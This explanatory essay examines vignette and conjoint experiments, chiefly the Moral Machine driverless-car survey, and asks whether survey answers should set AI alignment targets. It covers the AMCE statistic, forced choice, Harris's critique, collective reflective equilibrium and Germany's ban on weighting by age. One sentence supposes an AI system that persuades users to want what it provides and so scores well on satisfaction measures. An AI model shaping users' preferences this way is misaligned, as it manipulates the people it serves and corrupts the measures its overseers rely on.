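# Vignette experiments as evidence for what AI should align to

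## What a vignette experiment measures and how its answers reach an AI system

A vignette experiment is a survey that describes an invented situation, varies some of its details at random, and asks people what someone in it should do or believe. Sociologists, political scientists and market researchers have used such surveys for decades. AI researchers and companies now use the answers, together with other records of what people prefer, to decide how AI systems should behave and to score how well current systems behave.

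A driverless car's brakes have failed, and it must hit one of two groups of people on the road. One group is younger and the other older, and the researcher also varies how many people are in each group and whether they are crossing legally. The respondent reads this description, called a vignette, and picks the group the car should spare. The respondent then chooses again with a new pair of groups.

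### From answers to a number

Suppose the researcher collects 100 choices, each between a younger and an older group, and respondents spare the younger group in 75 of them. The younger groups' share is 0.75, the older groups' share is 0.25, and the difference is 0.50. That difference estimates the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced to political science. It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes and the others are averaged over. In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), slightly simplified:

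AMCE = average over A of [ P(chosen | younger, A) − P(chosen | older, A) ]

Here A stands for everything else about the scenario. Subtraction works because group size and legal crossing are assigned at random, so over many scenarios they are equally common among young and old groups. If the younger groups had usually been larger, the 0.50 would combine a preference for sparing the young with a preference for saving more lives. The invented 0.50 is close to the 0.49 that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) estimated for the effect of age in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which put car dilemmas of this kind to people online.

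A conjoint experiment varies many features at random at once, so that the researcher can estimate the weight of each from people's choices. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, give an example with ten features of imaginary candidates for US president. The features combine into more than 200,000 possible candidates, and 503 respondents judged 30 each, so most combinations never came up. This doesn't make the estimates worse, because every candidate a respondent judges provides information about all ten features. Bansak and colleagues showed the features in a table. They use the word "vignette" only for versions written as a paragraph, but they treat the two formats as one family and analyze them in the same way. In a study they cite that had real votes for comparison, the paragraph version gave effects in the same direction as the table but closer to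 zero.

A single-profile design shows one option at a time, while a paired design shows two side by side. The researcher can ask respondents to rate each option or use a forced choice, which offers only the competing options as answers. Forced choice may push people to think harder about trade-offs, but it also makes a respondent who thinks age should not count at all pick one of the two groups.

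The same attitudes can produce a different AMCE under a different design. In the worked example, every pair set young against old. If the researcher instead draws each group's age independently and collects 200 choices, about 100 pairs will be mixed, 50 will contain two younger groups and 50 will contain two older ones. Respondents with the same attitudes spare 75 younger groups in the mixed pairs and, because they must spare one group in every pair, 50 of the 100 younger groups in the all-young pairs. Younger groups are therefore spared 125 times out of 200, or 0.625, and older groups 25 plus 50 times out of 200, or 0.375. The AMCE is now 0.25.

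Ganter (2021) argues on similar grounds, in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, that the AMCE does not in general identify preferences, because it mixes them with effects of how the researcher composed the pairs. Ganter derives that when a feature's values are equally likely and drawn independently, the AMCE equals the difference found among pairs that differ on the feature, multiplied by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of values. The AMCE is therefore half that difference when the feature has two values and four-fifths of it when the feature has five.

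The measured preference also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose people favor the younger group by 0.80 when the groups are equal in size and by 0.20 when they are not. A survey with equal groups in half its scenarios gives an average of 0.50, while one with equal groups in 90% of them gives 0.74. Bansak and colleagues note that researchers often neglect this dependence when they interpret their results.

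They also warn that a positive AMCE does not mean a majority shares the preference. If 40 of 100 respondents always spare the young and the other 60 do so in only four choices out of ten, the younger group survives 64% of the time and the AMCE is 0.28 in favor of youth, although most respondents lean the other way. That average is what a campaign manager needs to know about how a candidate's age affects the vote. Someone deciding what a car should do probably also wants to know how many people hold each view, which requires the distribution of individual answers.

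### From a number to a target

An alignment target is the standard that developers train an AI system's behavior towards or score it against. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) use the phrase more narrowly, for the behavior wanted from the system. They call the values, moral judgments or social norms that make the behavior desirable the "normative concept", and find that papers on alignment often conflate the two. This is easy to do with the car survey, because its answers are moral judgments that can be worded as behaviors, such as "spare the younger group".

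A developer who uses vignette answers to decide how an AI system should act must make three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. They are that the answers express a stable attitude, that this attitude fits people's real decisions or the views they would hold on reflection, and that a system ought to act on it.

Political scientists have known since Philip Converse's work in 1964 that some people, asked the same question months apart, give answers that look close to random. They had no opinion and supplied one to be cooperative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A third problem is that people may read the question differently, which repeating it will not reveal. A rater who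 takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can each be consistent while answering different questions.

Answers to conjoint tasks are also inconsistent. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies and found that people who see two identical tasks moments apart pick the same option only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. If every answer has the same independent chance of misstating the person's preference, 75% agreement implies that roughly 15% of answers are wrong, and a true AMCE of about 0.71 would then appear as 0.50. Errors of this kind only shrink the result, but real errors can also favour some answers over others. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings of the sort developers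 use to train chatbots. They found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

They think ratings can still be useful. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and a system can reasonably learn from it, as long as the choice varies with relevant considerations and not with the wording or order of the options. They expect most people to have stable preferences when one option is plainly better.

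A stable attitude may still be a poor guide to conduct. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or approve in a hypothetical case, and a revealed preference is what their real, consequential choices show. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) collects psychological evidence that the two often diverge. In one study it cites, answers to dilemmas like the car case did not predict what people did in real dilemmas, and in another the divergence grew as the description gave less context. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* lists reasons to expect this, including that intentions predict action less well when the personal risk is high and that a vignette leaves out much of what shapes behavior in life. However, Bansak and colleagues cite a study in which some conjoint designs came close to the results of real Swiss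 votes on citizenship applications. Those voters were also deciding about a described person, so a survey can match their choices more easily than it can match behavior in an emergency on the road.

Real behavior is not always the better standard. A driver who swerves in half a second is acting on reflex, and few people would want a car to copy that reflex. Researchers therefore have to say whether they are using a survey to infer what people would actually do or what they would endorse after thinking. A survey could predict one well and the other badly.

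Views can also be stable and match behavior because something has shaped them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with an AI system partly creates the preferences that developers then try to satisfy. If so, a system that has persuaded its users to want what it provides will do very well on any measure of satisfied preferences. This problem affects a survey that a company repeats every year among its own users, but not one taken before people had used the system.

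Inferring what a system ought to do is a different kind of step, because it goes from facts about people to a norm. A landlord might say in a survey that he would turn away tenants of a certain ethnicity, say so again a year later, do it in practice, and stand by it after long reflection. His answers are stable, predictive and considered, but they give a letting system no reason to do the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general point with David Hume's observation that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. A recorded choice could reflect deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and the paper holds that no further behavioral data can resolve the ambiguity.

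That last claim is too strong. Asking again will expose many whims, and a comprehension check will catch many misunderstandings. But more data cannot supply the premise that links the finding to the norm, for instance "a public road system should follow what most people would approve on reflection". One could assume such a premise openly and use surveys to fill in the details. *The Specification Trap* answers that this only moves the gap. That is true, but other people can then see the premise and argue with it, which is better than leaving it implicit in a dataset. On age, the premise is itself disputed. A German ethics commission had already proposed in 2017 to prohibit distinctions by personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public preference they measured.

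### Three routes into an AI system

People's answers can become training data, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Researchers can also use people's answers as a benchmark, by giving a model the same scenarios and measuring how far its answers differ from theirs. Finally, a company can use the answers as evidence when writing a specification, the document that states how its models should behave. OpenAI, for example, collected public input on its specification.

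A model's score for agreeing with people is easy to misread. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares models with people on allocation problems, reports that a model may seem aligned in clear-cut cases and then diverge sharply in contested ones, so the choice of scenarios can make it look more aligned than it is. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) observes that this research has mostly dealt with descriptive ethics, meaning what people judge to be right, and has done comparatively little to represent or evaluate what is right. A model that matched the landlord's answers perfectly would therefore get full marks even if those answers were wrong.

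The routes also differ in who supplies the missing premise. Someone drafting a written rule reads the survey, decides whether it should count, and can be asked why. In training, the developer makes the same decision by choosing the data, often without anyone recording it as a moral one.

### How common the practice is

A review from August 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, gives some idea of how much alignment research relies on this general kind of data. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and coded them for what they assume about human values. Of these papers, 90% treat values as measurable and 82% use preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% start from principles. Most (79%) never define or describe values, and 91% do not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

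The review team's sampling method affects how widely those figures apply. The team began with four highly cited papers, all about training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Papers that cite the founding work on preference learning are likely to use preferences, so the 82% describes influential work in one line of research up to 2024, not all alignment research. Smart and colleagues do not claim completeness.

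Coding the papers also required judgment. Pairs of readers agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 85.5% of the time on preferences versus principles. But Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was only 0.27 and 0.37 respectively. Alpha is low partly because chance agreement is high when nearly every paper gets the same label. Still, it is safer to say "a large majority" than to rely on the exact percentages.

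The term "revealed preferences" can also mislead. The review's coding scheme contrasts it with "prescribed principles", following the economists' theory that behavior reveals people's goals. Clicking on the better of two chatbot replies is a behavior, but it lacks the real consequences that separate revealed from stated preferences in the survey literature. Much of what the review counts under preferences consists of such comparisons of model outputs, and only some of it resembles the car dilemma.

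Dönmez and Falenska drew their sample differently and found a less lopsided picture. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics by keyword for papers from 2022 to 2025, had annotators screen 790 titles and abstracts, and ended with 281 papers on the social side of alignment. They classify 75 of these, about 27%, as preference aggregation and optimization. The rest fall under safety constraints, bias and fairness, personalization and other headings. The 27% and the 82% are not directly comparable, because a paper on safety or personalization may also train on preference data, and "preferences" was one of the search terms. On the preference papers, though, the two reviews agree closely. Dönmez and Falenska report that these papers base their notion of what is socially desirable on the available ratings, and usually model the values, morals and norms behind those ratings only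 indirectly.

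## Deciding whether people's answers should count at all

A developer who wants to use survey answers as an alignment target first has to say what authority those answers have. The most detailed debate about this concerns the Moral Machine, an online survey of dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and includes four positions. The philosopher John Harris holds that popular preferences have no authority over rules about who lives and who dies. The survey's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, hold that experts should make the rules but need to know what the public thinks of them. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, treat the answers as one input, which policymakers should test against moral principles. Others give the answers democratic weight, because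 somebody has to choose and the choice affects everyone on the road. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, combine this democratic view with testing the answers against principles.

### Harris's argument

Harris made his case in "The Immoral Machine" (2020), where he called the survey "useless". Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, set out his reasons before rejecting most of them. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

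1. A rule for unavoidable crashes imposes death on innocent people who have not consented to it.
2. A democracy may do that only through a process that considers everything relevant, including the law.
3. Survey answers do not come from such a process. They are quick reactions from people who know little about the problem, whereas public morality has grown slowly out of history, art, literature and experience.
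4. Majority support does not make a moral view right, any more than a poll can settle whether the world is flat.
5. The answers therefore have no authority over the rule, and collecting them as if they had makes a grave matter look trivial.

Harris supports the second step with two English cases. In one, from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to survive. They were charged with murder, and necessity was no defense. In the other, surgeons had to wait for a long legal process before they could separate conjoined twins, an operation that would kill the weaker twin.

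Paulo and colleagues reply that legislators can change the law and may consult the public when they do, as long as they respect constitutional rights. They also find it circular to call a preference immoral because it conflicts with the law, since one could equally say the law should change. The sailors were acting in an emergency, whereas a regulator writes a general rule in advance and has time to ask people. The case of the twins arguably weakens Harris's argument, because it shows that a careful process can authorize a choice between lives but not that such a process must ignore public opinion.

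The comparison with a flat earth is a good argument against the view that a majority makes things right, but a weaker reason for refusing to treat people's answers as evidence. A surveyor can measure the earth without asking for opinions, but moral philosophers test their theories partly against their own reactions to particular cases. Savulescu and colleagues argue that if those reactions count and the public's do not, a few people with untypical lives decide for everyone, which they call "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers may not be steadier judges than the public either. Paulo and colleagues cite 2015 work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found no level of philosophical expertise that reduces the influence of order and framing on moral judgments.

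The third step holds up best. A session on the Moral Machine consists of 13 quick choices, and it would be odd to call the answers considered judgments. But this is an objection to how the researchers asked, and a survey that gave people information, time and a chance to hear other views would avoid much of it.

### What the survey's creators claimed

Harris also attacked a stronger claim than the creators defend. Awad and colleagues say they "very much agree" that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, and that the responses are not enough on their own to program a car. One of them, Jean-François Bonnefon, later explained that they had included social status and fitness to make clear that nobody should follow the results blindly. The creators want experts to know the public's preferences so that the experts can anticipate friction and prepare a justification when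 they decide against the majority, and neither use requires the public to be right. Huang (2019) keeps to this modest role for surveys in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, studying how people react to decisions by AI without presupposing that opinion surveys should supply principles for lawmakers or developers.

Forecasts of public reaction can be wrong too. Awad and colleagues suggest that a rule favoring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might anger people in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom, where the preference for sparing the law-abiding is weaker. But respondents in those three countries still preferred, on average, to spare the law-abiding, as they did in every country, and the survey did not measure anger. A researcher who wanted to forecast a backlash would do better to describe a crash, explain the rule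 the car had followed, and ask people what they thought of the manufacturer.

Awad and colleagues go beyond forecasting in one place, where they write that policymakers may use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker when experts cannot agree. This gives the answers real authority in the hardest cases, because a tie-breaker decides the outcome. One of the creators was bolder in a Behavioral Scientist article, *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, asking whether the responses could help build "a new kind of moral compass". These passages gave Harris some grounds for alarm, even though he misread the considered position.

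### From "most people prefer X" to "X is right"

At least four premises could link what people prefer to what a rule should be, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Premise | What follows if most people prefer X | What the survey has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judgments that people widely share are usually sound | X is probably right | That respondents understood the case, reflected on it and were not expressing a prejudice |
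| What is right depends on what a community believes | X is right for that community | The community's settled beliefs |
| Where experts reasonably disagree, the people who must live under a rule should have the deciding say | X is a legitimate rule, whether or not it is right | The views of all those people, each counting equally |
| A rule that provokes a backlash will delay cars that save lives | X is the prudent rule for now | How people would react to real crashes |

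The same data can satisfy one premise but not another. Thoughtless answers are poor evidence of what is right, but they may predict an angry reaction to a news story quite well. A worldwide sample helps show that a judgment is widely shared, but it is weak evidence of what the citizens of one country would accept as law.

The second premise would close the gap completely, and Paulo and colleagues note that some philosophers defend this kind of relativism. But if a community's beliefs determine what is right, someone who campaigns for an unpopular minority is wrong by definition until she has persuaded enough people.

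The first premise is more plausible, but it isn't enough on its own. Savulescu and colleagues accept that agreement across cultures gives a judgment some support. They also point out that almost everyone once believed women should be subordinate, and that a survey would probably find that people want cars to spare members of their own ethnic group. We need principles that don't come from the poll to tell a sound judgment from a common prejudice, because both can be widely shared.

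### Testing the answers against principles

Savulescu and colleagues base their method, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. Their method starts from the public's judgments instead of one person's, and aims at a policy instead of a complete moral theory. Policymakers first discard answers that depend on wording, order or passing mood, check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and make sure the sample represents the population. Then they compare the remaining preferences with several serious moral theories and with professional guidelines. Citizens' juries can contribute before the policymakers deliberate. A preference that fits most of the theories has a strong claim to shape policy, but one that conflicts with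 most of them has no such claim, however popular it is.

When only one person or a group of five can be saved, utilitarianism, which aims at the most well-being overall, favors saving the five. So does a simplified version of Rawls's contractualism, in which the right choice is the one you would make if you did not know which of the six people you were. Saving the larger group gives you a five-in-six chance of survival, while tossing a coin gives you one in two. A strict egalitarian would toss the coin because it gives everyone the same chance. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people saved the five. Since two of the three theories and nearly all respondents favor saving the five, the method supports taking the number of lives into account.

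The three theories all reject preferring women to men, so the Moral Machine's small preference for sparing women should not count. They disagree about age. Utilitarians would usually save the younger person because they have more life ahead, and contractualists plausibly would too, but a Kantian who insists on equal dignity would not. Savulescu and colleagues leave the question to further deliberation, and suggest that large age differences might count while small ones do not. For example, one might save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. In a later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu leans further towards the young, but says he has given no definitive argument for this.

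How much the public's answers affect the outcome here depends on choices the deliberators make. Someone has to pick the theories, and the verdict on numbers would look less secure if the list included two egalitarian theories. Policymakers most need help when some theories support a common intuition and others reject it, but Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no formula for those cases.

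The Moral Machine researchers' own screening also seems too lenient. They acknowledge that visitors to the site chose to take part and that young men were over-represented, but they are reassured by the size of the dataset and by the fact that no demographic group reversed any of the preferences. A large dataset doesn't correct for self-selection, and comparing groups by age, sex or income helps only with the traits the researchers recorded. People who enjoy judging imaginary crashes may differ from other people in ways those traits don't capture.

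### Why the public might have a claim to decide

The democratic argument begins from the fact that every driverless car's program affects who is killed, even if the manufacturer never considered a dilemma. In an example from Awad and colleagues, ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce the total from 100 to 20. The difference comes from small matters, such as how much room a car gives a cyclist when it overtakes, which shift a little risk from one person to another millions of times.

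Letting each owner decide would not work well. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But participants' willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its owner was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected the owner and family. If individual buyers make the choice, the consequences fall on pedestrians and cyclists who didn't buy the car.

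Someone has to choose for everybody, and moral disagreement makes it hard to leave the choice to experts alone. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* argues along these lines that large online studies can help inform such decisions. Savulescu and colleagues think that matching public preferences counts in a policy's favor, but that other reasons can outweigh it. They add that a law without public support is still legitimate if the public helped make it, for example by electing the legislators.

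That addition weakens the case for surveys in particular. A democratic decision has authority because the people who must live under it could all take part on equal terms, after a public argument, knowing that their votes would count. A website open to the whole world meets none of these conditions. A referendum comes closer, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu object in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that the results are often coarse and fail to capture the reasoning behind people's preferences. Even a proper vote can treat people unjustly, as when Swiss voters rejected citizenship applicants because of where they came from.

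Paulo and colleagues limit when lay opinion should inform regulation. It must not override constitutional rights, and researchers must elicit it carefully. They are also wary of a majority deciding against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population is elderly and a poll favors saving the elderly, the result may only reflect who was in the majority. Within those limits, they think the public's view should carry weight, partly because ignoring it would leave the decision to a few people whose judgment hasn't been shown to be better.

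### The German rule on personal features

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and the other members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The ninth of its 20 rules prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). This contradicts one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, which is to spare the young.

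Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It is therefore less strict than the coin-tossing egalitarianism that Savulescu and colleagues group it with. The Commission starts from a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would reduce them to instruments. The Commission thinks programming a car to minimize casualties could still be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Such programming would then have been in everyone's interest before anyone knew who the victims would be, much like compulsory vaccination.

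This test can settle some questions without a poll. Of the two programs in the cyclist example, the first cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, which is close to equal. The second cuts them by 99% and 5%, so it fails. A rule that spares the young also fails, because it protects them by exposing the old. A defender of the public's preference could answer that everyone who is old was once young, so an age rule, unlike a gender rule, might benefit each person over a whole life. But someone who is already 75 when the rule comes in would not have had its protection when young. The Commission does not address this argument. Its explanation of its own rule deals mainly with numbers and gives no separate reason for excluding age.

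Harris thinks the strength of the public's preference is no reason to change the rule. But he need not endorse a complete ban on considering age. According to Savulescu, Harris has argued in medical ethics that people have equal claims to treatment until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. On Harris's view, we would have to decide by argument whether anything similar should apply on the road.

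Awad and colleagues say that the German experts had no duty to follow the public, though they would benefit from knowing that many people disagreed. Using public opinion as a tie-breaker would not help with age, because the Commission reports no split on it. It might help when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. The Commission could not agree on what a car should do in that case and asked for further study. Bonnefon thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed".

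Collective reflective equilibrium would keep the ban on distinguishing by gender and reopen the question of age. The democratic standing of the principle against such distinctions has changed since 2017, because Germany wrote it into law. Under the 2021 statute, as Paulo and colleagues translate it, a car's accident-avoidance system may not provide for further weighting by personal characteristics where harm to human life is unavoidable. An appointed committee had proposed the principle, but elected legislators adopted it, which gives it a better democratic claim in Germany than millions of online responses from around the world.

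Paulo and Kirchmair reach the same result on age by adding human rights as a tie-breaker for unclear cases to the method of Savulescu and colleagues. They count age as unclear because the moral theories conflict and because 61.1% of people in a smaller survey chose to ignore age when given that option. They then settle the case by applying the right to non-discrimination. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, finds the proposal attractive but doubts that human rights add a new moral consideration, since they may only repeat what one of the theories already implies about equality. He also notes that rights can exclude a policy without showing which of the remaining ones to adopt.

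Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, raises the more practical difficulty that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and sometimes miscount how many people are present. He concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default instead of swerving. But a car with no rule about age can still protect children less well, because its sensors have more trouble detecting small bodies. Regulators now have to decide how much of this unequal protection to tolerate, and the Moral Machine's questions did not cover that.

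## Choosing the response options: the Moral Machine dispute

The Moral Machine found a strong preference for sparing the young, which German law forbids a car to act on. But respondents may have expressed that preference only because the survey made them choose between two answers. A critique and a reply in the same 2020 issue of *Nature* both present data but disagree about this.

### What the survey asked and found

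The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed, with one picture of the outcome if the car stayed on course and another of the outcome if it swerved. One to five characters died in each picture. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred, and then saw the next pair. They could leave at any point, but they had no option to answer that the car should ignore a difference between the two groups of characters.

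Awad and colleagues drew the characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six comparisons between characters, with two dilemmas per comparison, and the other was entirely random. The researchers also randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green light, a red light or no signal. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

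Awad and colleagues give exact figures for two of the nine effects, age and inaction, and show the others as bars in a chart. The table lists all nine from strongest to weakest.

| Dimension | Whom or what respondents favored | What the survey compared | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Equal numbers of each | Above 0.49 |
| Number | The larger group | A group against the same group plus one to four others | Above 0.49 |
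| Age | The younger | Children, adults and elderly people, matched by gender | 0.49 |
| Law | People crossing legally | Pedestrians against pedestrians | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Status | The higher-status | Executives against homeless people | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Fitness | The fitter | Athletes, ordinary adults and large people | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Gender | Women over men | The same characters in male and female versions | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
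| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Dilemmas without traffic signals | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | All dilemmas | 0.06 |

The 0.49 for age combines comparisons of children with adults and comparisons of adults with the elderly, so a regulator can't tell from it whether people favor a child over a 30-year-old as strongly as they favor a 30-year-old over an 80-year-old.

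The ranking also depends on how the researchers paired the characters. In the data behind these results, young characters always faced old ones, and men always faced women. Awad and colleagues expected that adding enough pairs of similar groups would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, and increase those of law, position and action. Crossing legally might then rank above being young, even if respondents' preferences stayed the same.

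The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. With so many decisions, the standard error for age is only 0.0008, so chance explains almost none of the 0.49. But the visitors selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. A larger sample also cannot correct for the missing response option, because every visitor faced the same two options.

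The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences for sparing people who obey the law over those who break it, or pedestrians over passengers.

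Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Respondents in economically unequal countries favored executives over homeless people more strongly, and countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues say such patterns support the survey's external validity, meaning that its results hold outside the experiment. The patterns do show that people weren't clicking at random. But if the answers reflected class prejudice, the preference for executives would also be stronger in unequal countries, and respondents may not want cars to act on their prejudices.

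### Adding a third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that when a survey makes people choose between killing men and killing women, it is hard to tell whether they want a self-driving car to ignore gender. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and randomly assigned each person to one of two questionnaires. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity.

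Both questionnaires replaced the pictured dilemmas with eight direct questions about how to program cars, one for each Moral Machine dimension except species. The first offered two answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The second added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. On the question about age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. It was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where people still preferred to save more.

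Since Bigman and Gray assigned the questionnaires at random, the extra option is the obvious explanation for the change. They excluded 647 people who failed an attention check, but these exclusions can't explain the result. One of the checks asked whether the questionnaire had offered equal treatment, so the exclusions could have affected the two groups differently. But even if all 647 had received the longer questionnaire and rejected equal treatment for men and women, 64% of that group would still have chosen equal treatment.

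Bigman and Gray say their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's. The directions match, but the size of the gender effect differs. Their gender split of 87.7% to 12.3% is a gap of about 75 points, while gender was among the weakest preferences in the Moral Machine. This would be expected if many people are only slightly inclined to save women. When gender is the only information given, even a slight inclination decides the answer. In a Moral Machine dilemma, the same person can base the choice on the traffic light or the number of people instead.

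People can consistently spare women when forced to choose and still prefer equal treatment when that option is available. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If a survey forced people to choose between Black and white victims, the combined answers might well show a racial bias, but that would not show that the respondents want racist cars on the road.

Equal treatment may also have attracted people because it sounds fair. It was the most popular answer even to whether the car should stay on course or swerve, where its meaning is unclear because the car has to do one or the other. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans and a blunter third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). They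 were divided on whether the car should consider lawfulness, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obey the law. Jaywalkers have arguably helped to cause the emergency, while being old or female does nothing to cause it, so a person can consistently want the car to ignore gender but consider conduct.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was preferred by 89.9% of participants. This is good evidence against a car that follows the whole Moral Machine ranking, but weaker evidence about any single feature in the ranking. Someone who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled by sacrificing homeless people would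 have had to choose the first car.

### The creators' reply

In *Reply to*, published in the same issue, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the method of asking can affect the result. They add that their method, unlike the direct questions, can measure how much each feature counts when it competes with others. A person who says that cars should treat children and elderly people equally hasn't told us what a car should do when the children crossed on red.

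Their main objection is that both unequal options in the first study specified whom the car would kill, while the equal option left out the word "kill". It could just as accurately have read "the self-driving car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer people would probably have chosen it. As evidence, they point to the second study, where the third option did mention killing and support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half the questions.

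Some of that fall may come from differences between the samples. The first study used British and American samples designed to resemble the population, while the second used volunteers from an American online panel with an average age of 35. The creators compare the two as if only the wording had changed. In the Moral Machine data, respondents' own age and other traits made little difference to their choices, so wording is probably the larger cause, but establishing that would require randomly assigning the two wordings within one sample. Even if wording explains the whole fall, large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status.

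The creators also had unpublished data that seemed to answer the criticism directly. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who thought age should not count could set the slider to the middle. No text described the middle position, so the wording could not make it more attractive than the ends.

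Awad and colleagues report the slider settings of 585,531 users. The settings showed the same strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, and the most common setting on those sliders was not the middle. The most common setting was the middle for gender, fitness, position and action, where the original preferences were weak. The settings differed from the earlier choices only on status, where users who had favored executives over homeless people in the dilemmas now tended to say that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had revealed an implicit bias and that respondents would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it.

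The sliders are a weaker check than they appear, because the website started each one at a rough estimate of the user's preference, inferred from the forced choices the user had just made. A visitor who had spared the young would usually find the age slider already moved towards the baby, and would have to drag it back to the middle to say that age should not count. People often adjust too little from a starting value, which psychologists call anchoring. The starting positions therefore account for part of the agreement between the sliders and the dilemmas.

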